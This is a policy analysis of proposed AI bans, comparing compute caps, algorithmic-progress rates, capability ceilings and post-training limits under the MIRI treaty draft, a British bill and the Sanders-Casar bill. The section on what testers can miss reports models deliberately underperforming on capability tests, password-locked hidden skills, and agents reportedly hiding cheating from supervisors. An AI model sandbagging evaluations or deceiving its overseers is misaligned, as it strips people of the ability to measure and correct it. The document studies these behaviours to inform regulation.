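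The last column shows a problem for any ban that leaves chatbots running. A provider with many millions of users needs enormous numbers of chips to answer them, and 100,000 of those chips could exceed the MIRI cap in an afternoon if used for training. Inspectors therefore have to tell whether the chips are answering questions or training a model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They estimate that if the coalition got rid of existing chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild its AI infrastructure, which would leave other countries plenty of time to intervene. They decided against this so that people could keep using existing models.

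The time also depends on what counts as one operation. Chips work faster in less precise number formats, so a developer might hope to get under a cap by switching to one. The MIRI draft prevents this by counting either the raw operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. The Miotti treaty counts 32-bit operations, which are conventionally worth two 16-bit ones each, so its cap of 10^24 is arguably about twice as generous as the same number would be under the MIRI draft.

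### Why MIRI chose a number below the frontier

MIRI starts from the fact that nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's errors at guessing the next fragment of text shrink as compute grows, but only while training methods and data stay the same, and both have been improving quickly. Even when the prediction holds, the error rate is a poor guide to whether a model can design a weapon.

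Given that ignorance, MIRI argues that setting the cap too high is worse than setting it too low. If the cap is too low, the world loses a great deal of useful technology. If it is too high, somebody may build a system that nobody can control. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when it is sensible to brake hard. The comparison is persuasive to someone who already believes in the danger. A person who thinks the danger is decades away, or that the next few models would save many lives in medicine, will weigh the losses from a low cap differently, and the choice of FLOP figure can't settle that disagreement.

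Two further reasons concern existing models. When MIRI set out its case, AI companies had begun to say that they couldn't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, and anecdotal evidence suggested that AI was speeding up AI development. If frontier models are already close to dangerous abilities, a cap at their level leaves no margin. This argument is stronger now that agents often finish software jobs of a day or more. MIRI justifies leaving today's frontier models in use on the grounds that they "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense". The same argument challenges that judgement, which gets harder to defend with each release.

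The cap looked severe in 2025 partly because it also allowed for progress before the treaty began. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after it published the draft, and by then a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a better model than it did in 2025.

MIRI also distinguishes two aims for a cap. Someone worried about job losses might want no new model to exceed the best old one, because even small improvements could put people out of work. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence and would in principle accept models somewhat better than today's. It recommends staying below the frontier only because it doesn't know how much improvement would be safe. A reader who is more confident about where the danger starts could accept all of MIRI's premises and choose a cap of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

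A higher cap would be easier to enforce, since a training run on 100,000 chips is much harder to hide than one on 1,000. MIRI admits this but gives it little weight. It describes its cap as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods and data that exist when the agreement starts.

### How fast a fixed cap loosens

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year as developers improve training methods and data. A fixed cap therefore permits increasingly capable models. If an existing model took M operations to train, the cap is C, and the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, then a training run at the cap matches that model after log(M/C) ÷ log(r) years.

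MIRI's draft assumes that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a rate taken from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as MIRI's cap allows. At that rate, the compute needed to match R1 would fall to the cap in about 15 months (log 4 ÷ log 3 = 1.26 years). Counting from R1's release in January 2025, a lawful training run could have produced an equally capable model from about April 2026.

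Most newer estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least compute that models from 2023 to 2025 had used to reach each level of a benchmark index. That minimum fell by 16 to 60 times a year, depending on how one averages the levels. Allowing for other evidence, the post forecasts about twentyfold progress over the following year, with a range from twofold to 200-fold.

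| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Run of 10^24 matches DeepSeek-R1 after | Run of 10^24 matches Grok 4 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Older data, 2012–2023 | 15 months | 5.7 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 7 months | 2.7 years |
| 20× | MIRI's expectation | 6 months | 2.1 years |
| 60× | MIRI's highest measurement | 4 months | 1.5 years |

If the compute needed to match a given model falls tenfold a year, a company could have trained a model as good as R1 under the cap by late summer 2025, before MIRI published its draft. Even if it falls only twofold a year, the slow end of both ranges, that would be possible by January 2027. So a treaty that came into force next year with a cap of 10^24 FLOP would very probably let a company train a new model as good as R1, although R1 itself took four times that much compute. No one could match Grok 4 under the cap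 until 2027 at the earliest, and probably not before 2028.

These rates are uncertain. Epoch AI collected published estimates for pretraining that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Developers often keep training compute secret, and models reach top scores on benchmarks too quickly for any one benchmark to track progress for long. Developers also tune models to do well on popular tests, so the compute needed for a good score may fall faster than the compute needed for real ability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gathers three estimates that cluster at three- to fourfold. Tenfold is a sensible middle figure, mainly because it is meant to include post-training, which the older figure leaves out and which accounts for much of the recent improvement.

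A cap might itself slow algorithmic progress, because part of the measured gain seems to come from methods whose full benefit appears only in large runs. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. Developers barred from larger runs would miss the larger savings. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, spending on compute drives better algorithms, so algorithms improve more slowly when compute grows more slowly. They assume that AI can't keep improving its own software without more hardware, and that assumption looks less safe if existing agents stay in service and do much of the research.

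Existing models also weaken a cap by helping to train new ones. Epoch AI thinks that much of the gain comes from better training data, including examples that a stronger model generates for a weaker one. In an early case of this technique, called distillation, the small model DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the training compute. If a ban leaves the 2026 flagships in use, they would be the best available teachers, and a developer under the MIRI cap could use one to generate millions of worked solutions and train on those. Inspectors would at least see the data for any run above 10^22, and the draft's list of approved techniques could exclude distillation. Under the American bill, as Stan and Roll Call describe it, nobody would inspect runs below the threshold.

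MIRI's main answer is to restrict research as well as training runs. Its draft would ban work on better general training methods, and runs above 10^22 could use only techniques on the approved list. If these restrictions held, the rate would fall towards one and the cap would stay as strict as the drafters intended. If some research continued anyway, the cap would loosen roughly on the schedule in the table. A single invention could also loosen it suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by about seven times, which is roughly two years' progress at the old rate.

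The Sanders-Casar pause would do less to keep models from becoming more capable, because accounts of the bill mention no comparable limit on research below its threshold of 10^25 operations. Grok 4 was trained with 50 times that much compute. If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls tenfold a year, a run just under the threshold would match Grok 4 about 20 months after its release, in the spring of 2027. Congress could hardly pass the bill much before then. The pause would still stop companies from building something far beyond Grok 4 by combining the new methods with enormous runs.

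### Whether FLOP tracks what people fear

Grok 4 shows how loosely training compute tracks ability. xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked the other laboratories' training methods. A measure of danger based on compute alone would have ranked Grok 4 as the most dangerous model of its time.

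This kind of mismatch is fairly harmless for a ban, since a model that took a lot of compute but has middling ability poses little danger. Drafters should worry more about a dangerous model that took little compute, which reasoning training makes more likely. DeepSeek-R1 is DeepSeek-V3 with further training in working through problems step by step, and its estimated training compute is only about a third higher (4×10^24 compared with 3×10^24). The further training turned an ordinary chat model into one that rivalled OpenAI's best reasoning model of a few months before.

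A training cap also doesn't limit gains from inference. A company could train a model just under 10^24 and then run it on one problem for a week across thousands of chips. Scher and colleagues concede that the trend toward using more compute for inference, which began with OpenAI's first reasoning models, could undermine their agreement if governments wait too long, and that controls on inference would be more invasive. Of the five proposals, only Aguirre's sets a numerical limit on inference. His limit of 10^20 operations a second corresponds to about 200,000 H100s at the useful speed assumed above, so it would constrain only the very largest systems.

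MIRI agrees that compute is a rough guide to a model's abilities and says it would rather limit those abilities directly. But it argues that nobody can say what a model will be able to do until it exists, which may be too late if the model is dangerous. A developer is unlikely to exceed a compute cap by accident, outsiders can verify the total from the chips, and the cost of a run rises with its compute. A cap can also work without ranking models correctly, as long as it is low enough that nothing trained beneath it is catastrophic. A drafter can believe that a cap of 10^24 is low enough while accepting that some models trained with that much compute are much better than others.

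That reply answers the complaint about Grok 4 better than the complaint about inference. If a modest model becomes dangerous when its owner runs it at great scale, no training cap set at a useful or tolerable level would have stopped it from being trained. A compute cap can therefore serve as one limit among several.

### When every lawful successor is worse

A cap below the frontier would make new models less capable than those already on sale. At tenfold progress a year, a new model trained with 10^24 FLOP would trail the flagships of December 2026 by two to four years of progress, depending on where those flagships fall in the estimated range. If a research ban succeeded, the gap would never close, and any replacement for the flagships would be weaker.

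The three companies that own those models would benefit most. A newcomer could afford the lawful maximum of about a million dollars in compute, but its product would lose to an incumbent's in almost any comparison. Customers would have little reason to switch, even if the newcomer's model were more honest or harder to misuse. This would harm safety as well as competition, because a developer who found a better way to train a trustworthy model couldn't use it to train a new model as capable as those in use. Incumbents couldn't either, and could only patch their existing models within the limit on post-training.

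MIRI could reply in three ways. First, it could say that the cap is a precaution worth the loss, which is consistent but doesn't help anyone who depends on better models. Second, it could say that progress before the starting date raises the capability achievable with 10^24 operations, which is true and probably underrated, as the calculations for R1 suggest. Third, it could point out that the draft lets the Coalition Technical Body authorise exceptions, including runs above the cap, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considers safe. These exceptions would allow a specialised medical model, but they wouldn't obviously allow better successors to today's general-purpose chatbots, which the cap rules out.

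Scher and colleagues also point to arms control, where treaties have set limits below what states already possessed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the displacement of warships, and the signatories had to scrap dozens of large ships to comply. But that precedent fits the Miotti treaty better than MIRI's own, because the naval limits applied to old and new ships alike, while the MIRI draft lets existing models above the cap stay in use and restricts only new ones. Withdrawing those existing models or raising the cap would remove the asymmetry, but either change would give up something MIRI wanted to keep.

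Raising the cap to 10^26 would bring lawful successors much closer to the flagships. Without control over research, a new model could also equal Grok 4 within about eight months of Grok 4's release if progress is tenfold a year, and would then surpass it. The factor of 100 between 10^24 and 10^26 equals two years of progress at tenfold a year, or a little over four at threefold. If the research ban works, that margin lasts indefinitely and the lower cap may be needlessly strict. If the ban fails, the lower cap provides those two to four years of delay, which matters a lot to someone who expects superintelligence soon.

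### Changing the number later

Drafters expect the first cap to need revision before long. Under the Miotti treaty, the parties would meet at least once a year to review it, and the text recognises that better algorithms and even new ways of prompting will reduce the computing that dangerous systems need. An international agency would later take over adjusting the cap. The agency could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could itself build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

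Under the MIRI draft, the Coalition Technical Body can demand copies of models from training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, including the finished version, and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities. These inspections would give it evidence of what models trained with a given amount of compute can now do, which would inform revisions to the cap. Its director-general can change the cap in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a lasting cut to the cap, perhaps because its own companies were doing well under the old one.

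If progress were tenfold a year, the Council would have to lower the cap to 10^23 after one year and 10^22 after two to hold ability steady. Sixteen H100s can do 10^22 in two weeks, so the limit on private clusters would have to shrink at the same pace, from 16 H100s to about a sixth of one. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so after two years inspectors would be policing ordinary gaming computers. At threefold progress a year, this would happen after about four years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. This is the strongest reason they give for restricting research instead of relying on ever lower caps.

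Thresholds that only trigger scrutiny come under pressure to rise. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, if spending kept growing. An office set up to test a handful of very large models under S.2938 would face a long queue, and its staff would want the threshold raised. A prohibition creates no queue, since nobody may lawfully cross the threshold, but the models just beneath it keep improving, so the officials enforcing it would want it lowered. A law that uses one number for both purposes, as the Sanders-Casar bill would once its pause turns into a licensing system, will face pressure from officials to move it in both directions.

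MIRI's summary of May 2026 keeps the cap of 10^24 from its draft of November 2025, although MIRI estimated between the two that the compute needed for a given ability was falling about twentyfold a year. At that rate, a model trained at the cap in May could match one that needed more than four times as much compute in November. MIRI chose a low number partly to absorb a delay of one to two years. But if the compute needed kept falling tenfold to twentyfold a year, a government that copied the figure into a treaty at the end of 2027 would adopt a cap 100 to 400 times looser in effect than when MIRI first published it.

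## Holding capability at today's level by testing

A capability ceiling limits how well a model may perform on tests, so better training methods don't weaken it as they weaken a compute cap. It could let a huge model with ordinary abilities stay on sale but would bar a small one with expert hacking skills. Some advocates in PauseAI, a movement that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, ask for the simplest version, a ceiling at the current level of capability.

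Today's level of capability is hard to define because a model has many abilities, and they don't improve together. A new model may be far better than its predecessor at mathematics and no better at persuading people. A law could cap every ability, which would forbid nearly every useful update, or only the few that matter most for safety.

ControlAI took the second course in its British bill. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by Leahy and Alfour, explains the underlying distinction between superintelligence and its precursors. They use "superintelligence" only for systems powerful enough to outcompete humanity as a whole. Precursors are the tools, techniques and resources critical to building such systems, and Leahy and Alfour count today's AI systems among them. In their view, a country gains by banning superintelligence even if it acts alone. Precursors are useful in war, biology, mathematics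 and software, so a country that gave them up alone would weaken itself. They therefore want international agreements on precursors that take effect only once enough countries have joined.

Unlike the essay's proposal, the British bill would restrict the improvement of precursors in Britain whether or not any other country did the same. ControlAI could argue that companies train few frontier models in Britain, so the country would lose little by going first.

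### Four skills and a rule against improving them

Section 5 of ControlAI's bill defines a precursor skill as a capability whose improvement suggests that a system is getting closer to superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to list four such skills in regulations and could add more with Parliament's approval.

| Skill | What the system can do independently |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity attack | Gain unauthorised access to computer systems or networks |
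| Human manipulation | Persuade or deceive people into acts that would foreseeably cause serious harm or endanger the public |
| Financial resource acquisition | Obtain or control enough money, credit or income to buy infrastructure, services or staff |
| High-risk technology development | Design, make, modify or procure technology that poses a substantial risk to the public, such as biological weapons or dangerous robots |

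A system acts independently if the people involved play a nominal part, or only supply resources, access or labour at its direction. If an agent hacks by telling a person what to type, the hacking is still the agent's. A security consultant who plans an attack and asks a chat model to check each step is using her own skill, and the model's contribution probably doesn't count as independent action.

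Section 7 makes it a crime to intentionally engage in activities designed to produce a "material improvement" in one of these skills. A company that set out to build a better automated hacking tool would commit the bill's most serious offence, even if it planned to sell the tool to banks to test their own security. The bill expressly rules out the defence that the work was meant to do good or was an offshoot of other research.

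Companies without that aim can still commit the offence recklessly under section 8, where a material improvement creates the presumption of substantial risk. The court must then consider whether the company ignored warnings or test results, and whether it took precautions beyond the required ones. The court gives no credit for precautions that only manage the risks of a superintelligence once somebody has built it. Training a model to refuse hacking requests looks like such a precaution, since it stops customers from using the model's hacking skill but leaves that skill in the weights.

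Section 13 tells developers what they must do in advance. The Home Secretary must require them to filter out training data likely to improve the four skills, to avoid rewarding those skills in post-training, and to watch for other abilities that might carry over. Before making these rules, the Home Secretary must give Parliament a "precautionary assessment" that explains the threats, how each precaution reduces them, and why the rules go no further than necessary. Ministers must review it at least every six months. A developer who skips a precaution without a reasonable excuse would owe a fine tied to worldwide turnover. (The penalty clause cites the wrong subsection, which Parliament would have to correct.)

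An improvement is material if an expert in evaluating AI would see it as a "meaningful increase" in the system's capacity. Regulations may specify tests and thresholds, but a court would treat the results as evidence, not conclusive proof. A company that stayed under every official threshold could still be prosecuted if the prosecutor's expert considered the improvement material.

The offence is improvement, so a model's existing capabilities become the baseline. Except under emergency directions, a hosted model that is good at hacking but not superintelligent is allowed to keep that ability at its current level.

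### Traits that the American bill would forbid outright

The Sanders-Casar bill sets no baseline at today's capability level. It would ban systems with any of six precursor traits, defined as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, so an existing model with one of these traits would be banned even if its owner never improved it. According to Reason, the deployment ban also covers use inside the company.

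Reason and Roll Call together name five of the six traits: automating or greatly accelerating AI research, hacking, giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's office that lists this among the dangerous abilities the ban would cover.

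Today's models clearly have two of these traits. The sponsors' press release described them as able to hack into computers, and government tests discussed below confirm this. Any chat model can also write a convincing lie on request, and OpenAI's agents reportedly tried to hide their cheating from their supervisors.

The evidence on AI research is newer. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a November 2026 study of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The study found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI doing research probably accounted for more than half of the acceleration. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's own figure that AI completed 26% of the company's research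 and development work in August with only high-level supervision.

"Automate" seems more likely to be disputed in court than "greatly accelerate". Reason takes the opposite view, arguing that "automate" needs no adverb and plainly covers such models. But a defence lawyer could say that doing a quarter of the work does not automate "the process". A doubling of speed is harder to dispute, because Anthropic's own safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as "dramatic" acceleration. The company told investors it might "imminently" reach that threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that the company already has. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study.

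The other traits depend more on interpretation. "Uplift" depends on the baseline, since a model may help much more than a search engine but add little to a trained biologist's abilities. A hosted chat model can't rewrite its own weights, but an agent with a command line can edit the prompts, memory and code around it, which are arguably among its "functions". Stan reports that the sponsors' summary of the bill describes self-modification as a warning sign, which sounds milder than a ban.

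Congress also legislated by traits in its 1994 assault weapons ban, which identified guns partly by named model and partly by features. Critics objected that many of the features were cosmetic while more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. A ban on the capacity to deceive has a different fault, since it covers nearly every chat model ever sold. The sponsors could fix the list by adopting the British idea of forbidding only systems that are materially better at a listed trait than existing models, but they would have to specify which existing models they meant.

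### Which model sets the level

The British bill doesn't specify a reference model or date. This causes little trouble for post-training, because testers can compare a product before and after the update. But a new model's weights start as random numbers, and at that stage it can't hack. If the law compares the finished model with the untrained one, any competent model would count as a material improvement, even if it were weaker than a dozen already on sale.

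Comparing a new model with its developer's previous one would let the leading company keep its lead, hold its rivals below it, and give a newcomer no allowance. Comparing it with the best model on the market would let every company catch up. The highest level of danger would stay the same, but more companies would reach it. This reading comes closest to a halt at the current level, although the bill's wording ("the AI system's capacity") better fits comparing a system with itself.

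Drafters also have to decide what software testers may put around the model, because it can change the score substantially. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test that places the player in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 and reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every environment, while frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize's results in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives a score of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard setup.

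If a government had set the limit at Claude's 79%, GPT-6.2 Astra would be lawful on the standard setup and well over the limit on the adapted one, even though its weights are the same. A fixed score could therefore put existing models over the limit whenever someone writes better scaffolding. The government could instead keep a copy of the reference model and test it beside each new one, giving both the best scaffolding available at the time. The limit would then rise as scaffolding improved, but no new model could do much more than the old one under the same conditions. This seems the better choice for anyone who wants to keep existing products in use.

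The choice of date matters even more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures their hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to take over. Its report of 1 December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, describes a hardened company network with no deliberately built way in. Both models took it over unaided in every run they completed, and did original security research to do so. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. No model had taken over even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did.

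| Ceiling fixed at the end of | Best ARC-AGI-3 result | Hardest AISI network a model had taken over |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Under 1% | None |
| April 2026 | No score cited here | Small and weakly defended |
| November 2026 | 79% on the standard setup, 100% on an adapted one | Large and hardened |

A ceiling at the April level would rule out both Astra models, while a ceiling at the November level would allow them and let other models match them. The institute put the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168 and judged that the result supports OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of both models' hacking abilities. Anyone who finds that level intolerable would have to choose an earlier date and take models off the market.

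Both series also show how quickly a test stops being useful. In March, ARC-AGI-3 barely distinguished frontier models because they all failed it. By November, a model had the maximum score, so a legal limit based on that score could not exclude a more capable successor. The hardest cyber range has the same problem, because a model succeeded every time and a much better hacker would too. Testers can still compare how much money or time each model needs, or add human defenders who fight back, but they then have to run the reference model through the new test too.

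A six-monthly review is slow by comparison. If ministers had presented their precautionary assessment on 1 April 2026, the next would have been due by 1 October, four weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and two months before AISI published its results. AISI's *Technical primer* warns that AI's contribution to AI research could make progress too fast for institutions to measure. If models now improve twice as fast as they did, they change as much in the six months between reviews as they used to in a year.

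The freeze would also not cover models developed entirely abroad. Section 38 confines the offences to activities in Britain, including those where a substantial part of the technical or organisational work happens there, and the ban on deployment covers only superintelligence itself. An American company could therefore train a model at home that is much better at hacking, then sell it in London, and the Home Secretary would have to rely on an emergency direction to stop it. Google DeepMind would find it much harder to avoid the rule because its headquarters are in London.

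### What testers can miss

A test can show that a model has an ability, but a model that fails the test may still have it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, might have taken over AISI's hardest network with better scaffolding. If testers underestimate the reference model, they set the ceiling too low and restrict harmless products, and if they underestimate a new model, they can let a dangerous one through.

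Tests can also overstate a model's capability. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, had nobody defending the network, and gave the models extra starting access through a setup error. These conditions are suitable for finding out what the weights can do, but a company's defence lawyer would cite each one to argue that the product the company sells is far less capable.

Chance also makes it hard to tell whether an update has made a model more capable. Suppose that an agent takes over a test network in 10 of 20 attempts, and an updated version does so in 14 of 20. If the two were equally good, a gap that large would still appear about one time in five. With 400 attempts each, a gap of about seven percentage points would be statistically significant by the usual standard. At $168 an attempt, those 800 attempts would cost about $134,000, which a flagship developer could easily afford but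 would be a real expense for a university.

Even with good measurements, a large gain can go unnoticed if it happens in small steps. Monthly updates that each add three points add 36 in a year, though an expert might not call any single one meaningful. Comparing each version with a reference model from a fixed date, rather than with last month's version, would reveal the total gain.

Developers have a motive to make their models look weak. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. The British bill guards against similar cheating by letting inspectors test a system without the company watching and forbidding the company to keep the test's contents. That should stop a developer from training a model to fail particular questions.

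Capability tests do not stop a model from deliberately underperforming on its own initiative. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, studied this behavior in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024) by giving models arithmetic problems along with a document explaining that a score above 50% would lead the developers to remove the models' arithmetic ability. Some models scored lower than they did when high scores carried no penalty. A capability ceiling would create the same situation in practice, because a high score would keep the model off the market.

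Further training can reveal some hidden abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good examples often brought the skill back without the password. British inspectors might not be able to use this method. Section 25 lets them "operate, test and interact with" a system, and they would have to argue that post-training a company's model counts as testing it.

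Hacking is also the easiest of the four skills to test, because testers can attack a replica network without harming anyone. The bill's manipulation skill involves getting people to seriously harm themselves or others, which no ethical experiment can do. Testers have to use role-play or harmless requests and guess how far the results carry over, so a finding of "material improvement" in manipulation would depend largely on expert opinion.

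### Improvements that nobody intended

Finding a flaw in another company's program takes much the same skill as finding one in your own, so a model that gets better at programming will usually get better at hacking. The bill's precautions cover this by requiring developers to identify and manage abilities that could produce "transferable gains" in a precursor skill. A company that improves a coding assistant for ordinary customers hasn't designed anything to improve hacking, so it doesn't commit the intentional offence. If the model's hacking score rises anyway, the presumption of risk applies, and the company's defence is that it wasn't reckless.

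To make that defence credible, a developer would test intermediate versions throughout training and stop or return to an earlier one when a restricted skill began to improve. Filtering the training data would help most where a skill depends on specific knowledge, such as how to cultivate a particular pathogen. It would help much less with hacking, because a model can develop that skill from general ability at coding and long tasks.

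The other skills also overlap with ordinary products. An agent that runs an online shop and pays for its own servers shows some ability to acquire financial resources. One that designs delivery drones comes close to high-risk technology development, which is defined to include unmanned systems that can cause physical harm. Many of the abilities companies want in the next generation of agents are close to one of the four skills, so strict enforcement would come close to freezing general-purpose agents, though it would still allow better translation or weather forecasting.

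Ministers could soften the rule's effect. The bill requires the burden on a developer to be proportionate to the risk, and an expert might count only large gains as "meaningful". But a lenient reading would let hacking ability improve steadily alongside programming, and the rule is meant to prevent that. Any threshold involves this trade-off as long as the two skills rise together.

Some developers will discover only after months of training that their improved coding assistant has also become much better at hacking. The bill would require the Home Secretary to set up a self-reporting scheme for such cases, so that fear of prosecution doesn't deter companies that took the prescribed measures from disclosing accidental results. The bill doesn't settle whether a company that reports such a model may keep it.

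## Letting existing models stay in use: what may still be changed

A company that keeps a permitted model on sale will want to patch it, adapt it for customers and improve it. The British bill's test for each change is whether an expert would see a meaningful gain in a listed skill. A law could instead treat any change to the weights file as creating an unlawful new model. That rule is the easiest to check, because an inspector can compute a digital fingerprint of the file and compare it with a registered one, but it would stop a company from repairing a dangerous fault. MIRI's treaty draft limits the compute a developer may use to change an old model.

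### How the MIRI draft keeps old models running

None of the draft's fifteen articles specifically addresses existing models, which stay lawful because the main prohibition is on training. In their commentary on chip monitoring, Scher and colleagues mention legitimate reasons to run services "like (extant versions of) ChatGPT". That covers the versions that exist when the treaty takes effect, while any later version from OpenAI is subject to the limits on training.

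The draft widens the term "post-training" to cover any training of a model created before the agreement. Otherwise, a company could train an old model on a vast amount of new text, call it more pretraining, and claim the larger allowance for new models. Post-training would be illegal above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the cap for new models. Up to that limit, the rules are the same as for new models, so only runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval.

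Scher and colleagues chose this limit with open-weight models in mind. They think it is infeasible to stop people from using weights that are already public, but feasible to stop large modifications, which take a lot of chips.

The allowance is generous for small repairs. Training on one token (a word or fragment of a word) takes about six operations for every weight the model uses to process it. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses about 32 billion of its trillion weights at a time. For this model, 10^23 operations would cover roughly 500 billion tokens, about eighty times the text of the English Wikipedia, and the unsupervised allowance would cover a tenth as much. Both would cover less text for a flagship model that uses more weights per token.

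The limit is much tighter for training that produces reasoning models. Judging by the rounded estimates, DeepSeek used up to 10^24 FLOP to turn V3 into R1, as much as ten times what the draft would allow.

The limit also applies to each run separately, and neither the definitions nor the training article requires successive runs to be added together. A developer could make fifty runs of just under 10^22 FLOP, each starting from the result of the last, and use nearly five times the limit without asking anyone. Inspectors would probably treat such a chain as one run, but the treaty ought to say so. Under a cumulative limit, though, a provider that had used up its allowance could no longer retrain a model to fix a safety problem. Drafters could avoid that by keeping a separate allowance for repairs.

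The Sanders-Casar pause is more open to interpretation, because published accounts mention no separate limit on post-training. If "developing" a system includes improving one that is already above the bill's threshold, the pause would stop almost every update to a flagship model. Otherwise, companies could keep improving their old models indefinitely.

### How much each change can add

Some changes alter the weights and others work around them. The MIRI draft limits the former and mostly leaves the latter alone.

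| Change to a model in service | Alters its weights? | Treatment under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| New safety filter or instructions | No | No compute limit |
| Retraining to fix a fault | Yes | Free below 10^22 FLOP, illegal above 10^23 |
| Fine-tuning for a customer | Yes, in that customer's version | Same |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Same |
| Training a new, smaller model on its outputs | No | Free below 10^22 FLOP, illegal above 10^24 |
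| New tools | No | No compute limit |
| Longer reasoning | No | No compute limit |

**Safety patches** are the easiest change to defend. A provider can often make one without changing the weights, by adding a filter that blocks dangerous requests or by editing the model's standing instructions. But a patch can make a product look more capable. When Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, OpenAI's filters blocked five tasks, which Cursor scored as failures. A more accurate filter would have raised the score without making the model more capable. To avoid this problem, a freeze should require testers to compare versions with the filters off.

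**Customer fine-tuning** usually aims at a house style or a specialised vocabulary, and a freeze could allow it with little risk if it stopped there. But small training runs can change much more than style or vocabulary. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained an open-weight Alibaba model on 1,000 questions with worked solutions that a Google model had written. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. On a 30-question American mathematics competition, the model went from 8 correct answers to 15. A test with so few questions is noisy, but the model's score on a separate set of graduate-level science questions also rose, from 49% to 57%.

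That run used roughly 10^19 FLOP, about a thousandth of the level at which MIRI's monitoring starts. A limit low enough to catch it would also catch most of the customization that businesses pay for. A compute limit therefore can't separate the two, and someone would have to look at the training data or test the resulting model.

**Reinforcement learning** has produced the largest documented gains. The clearest public case is Cursor's series of programming models. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large body of code, then had it attempt realistic programming tasks and reinforced the successful attempts.

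| Model | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 as released | 36.0 | 47.3 | 65.1 |
| Composer 2, built from it | 61.3 | 61.7 | 73.7 |

Composer 2 came close to GPT-5.4, which scored 63.9 on CursorBench. But Cursor built CursorBench from its own engineers' work and trained Composer 2 on similar tasks, so one would expect the biggest gain there. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software bugs, Moonshot had reported 73.0 for the original Kimi using Moonshot's own test setup, which would make the gain less than a point. A freeze that let companies train old models on specialised work would produce some models that are very good at that work, with a smaller improvement in general ability.

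Gains of this kind can take a lot of compute. Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor built Composer 1.5 from the same pretrained model as Composer 1 but with twenty times as much reinforcement learning, and that post-training took more compute than pretraining. The Terminal-Bench score rose from 40.0 to 47.9. If pretraining took roughly 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI limit would have stopped the project long before it finished.

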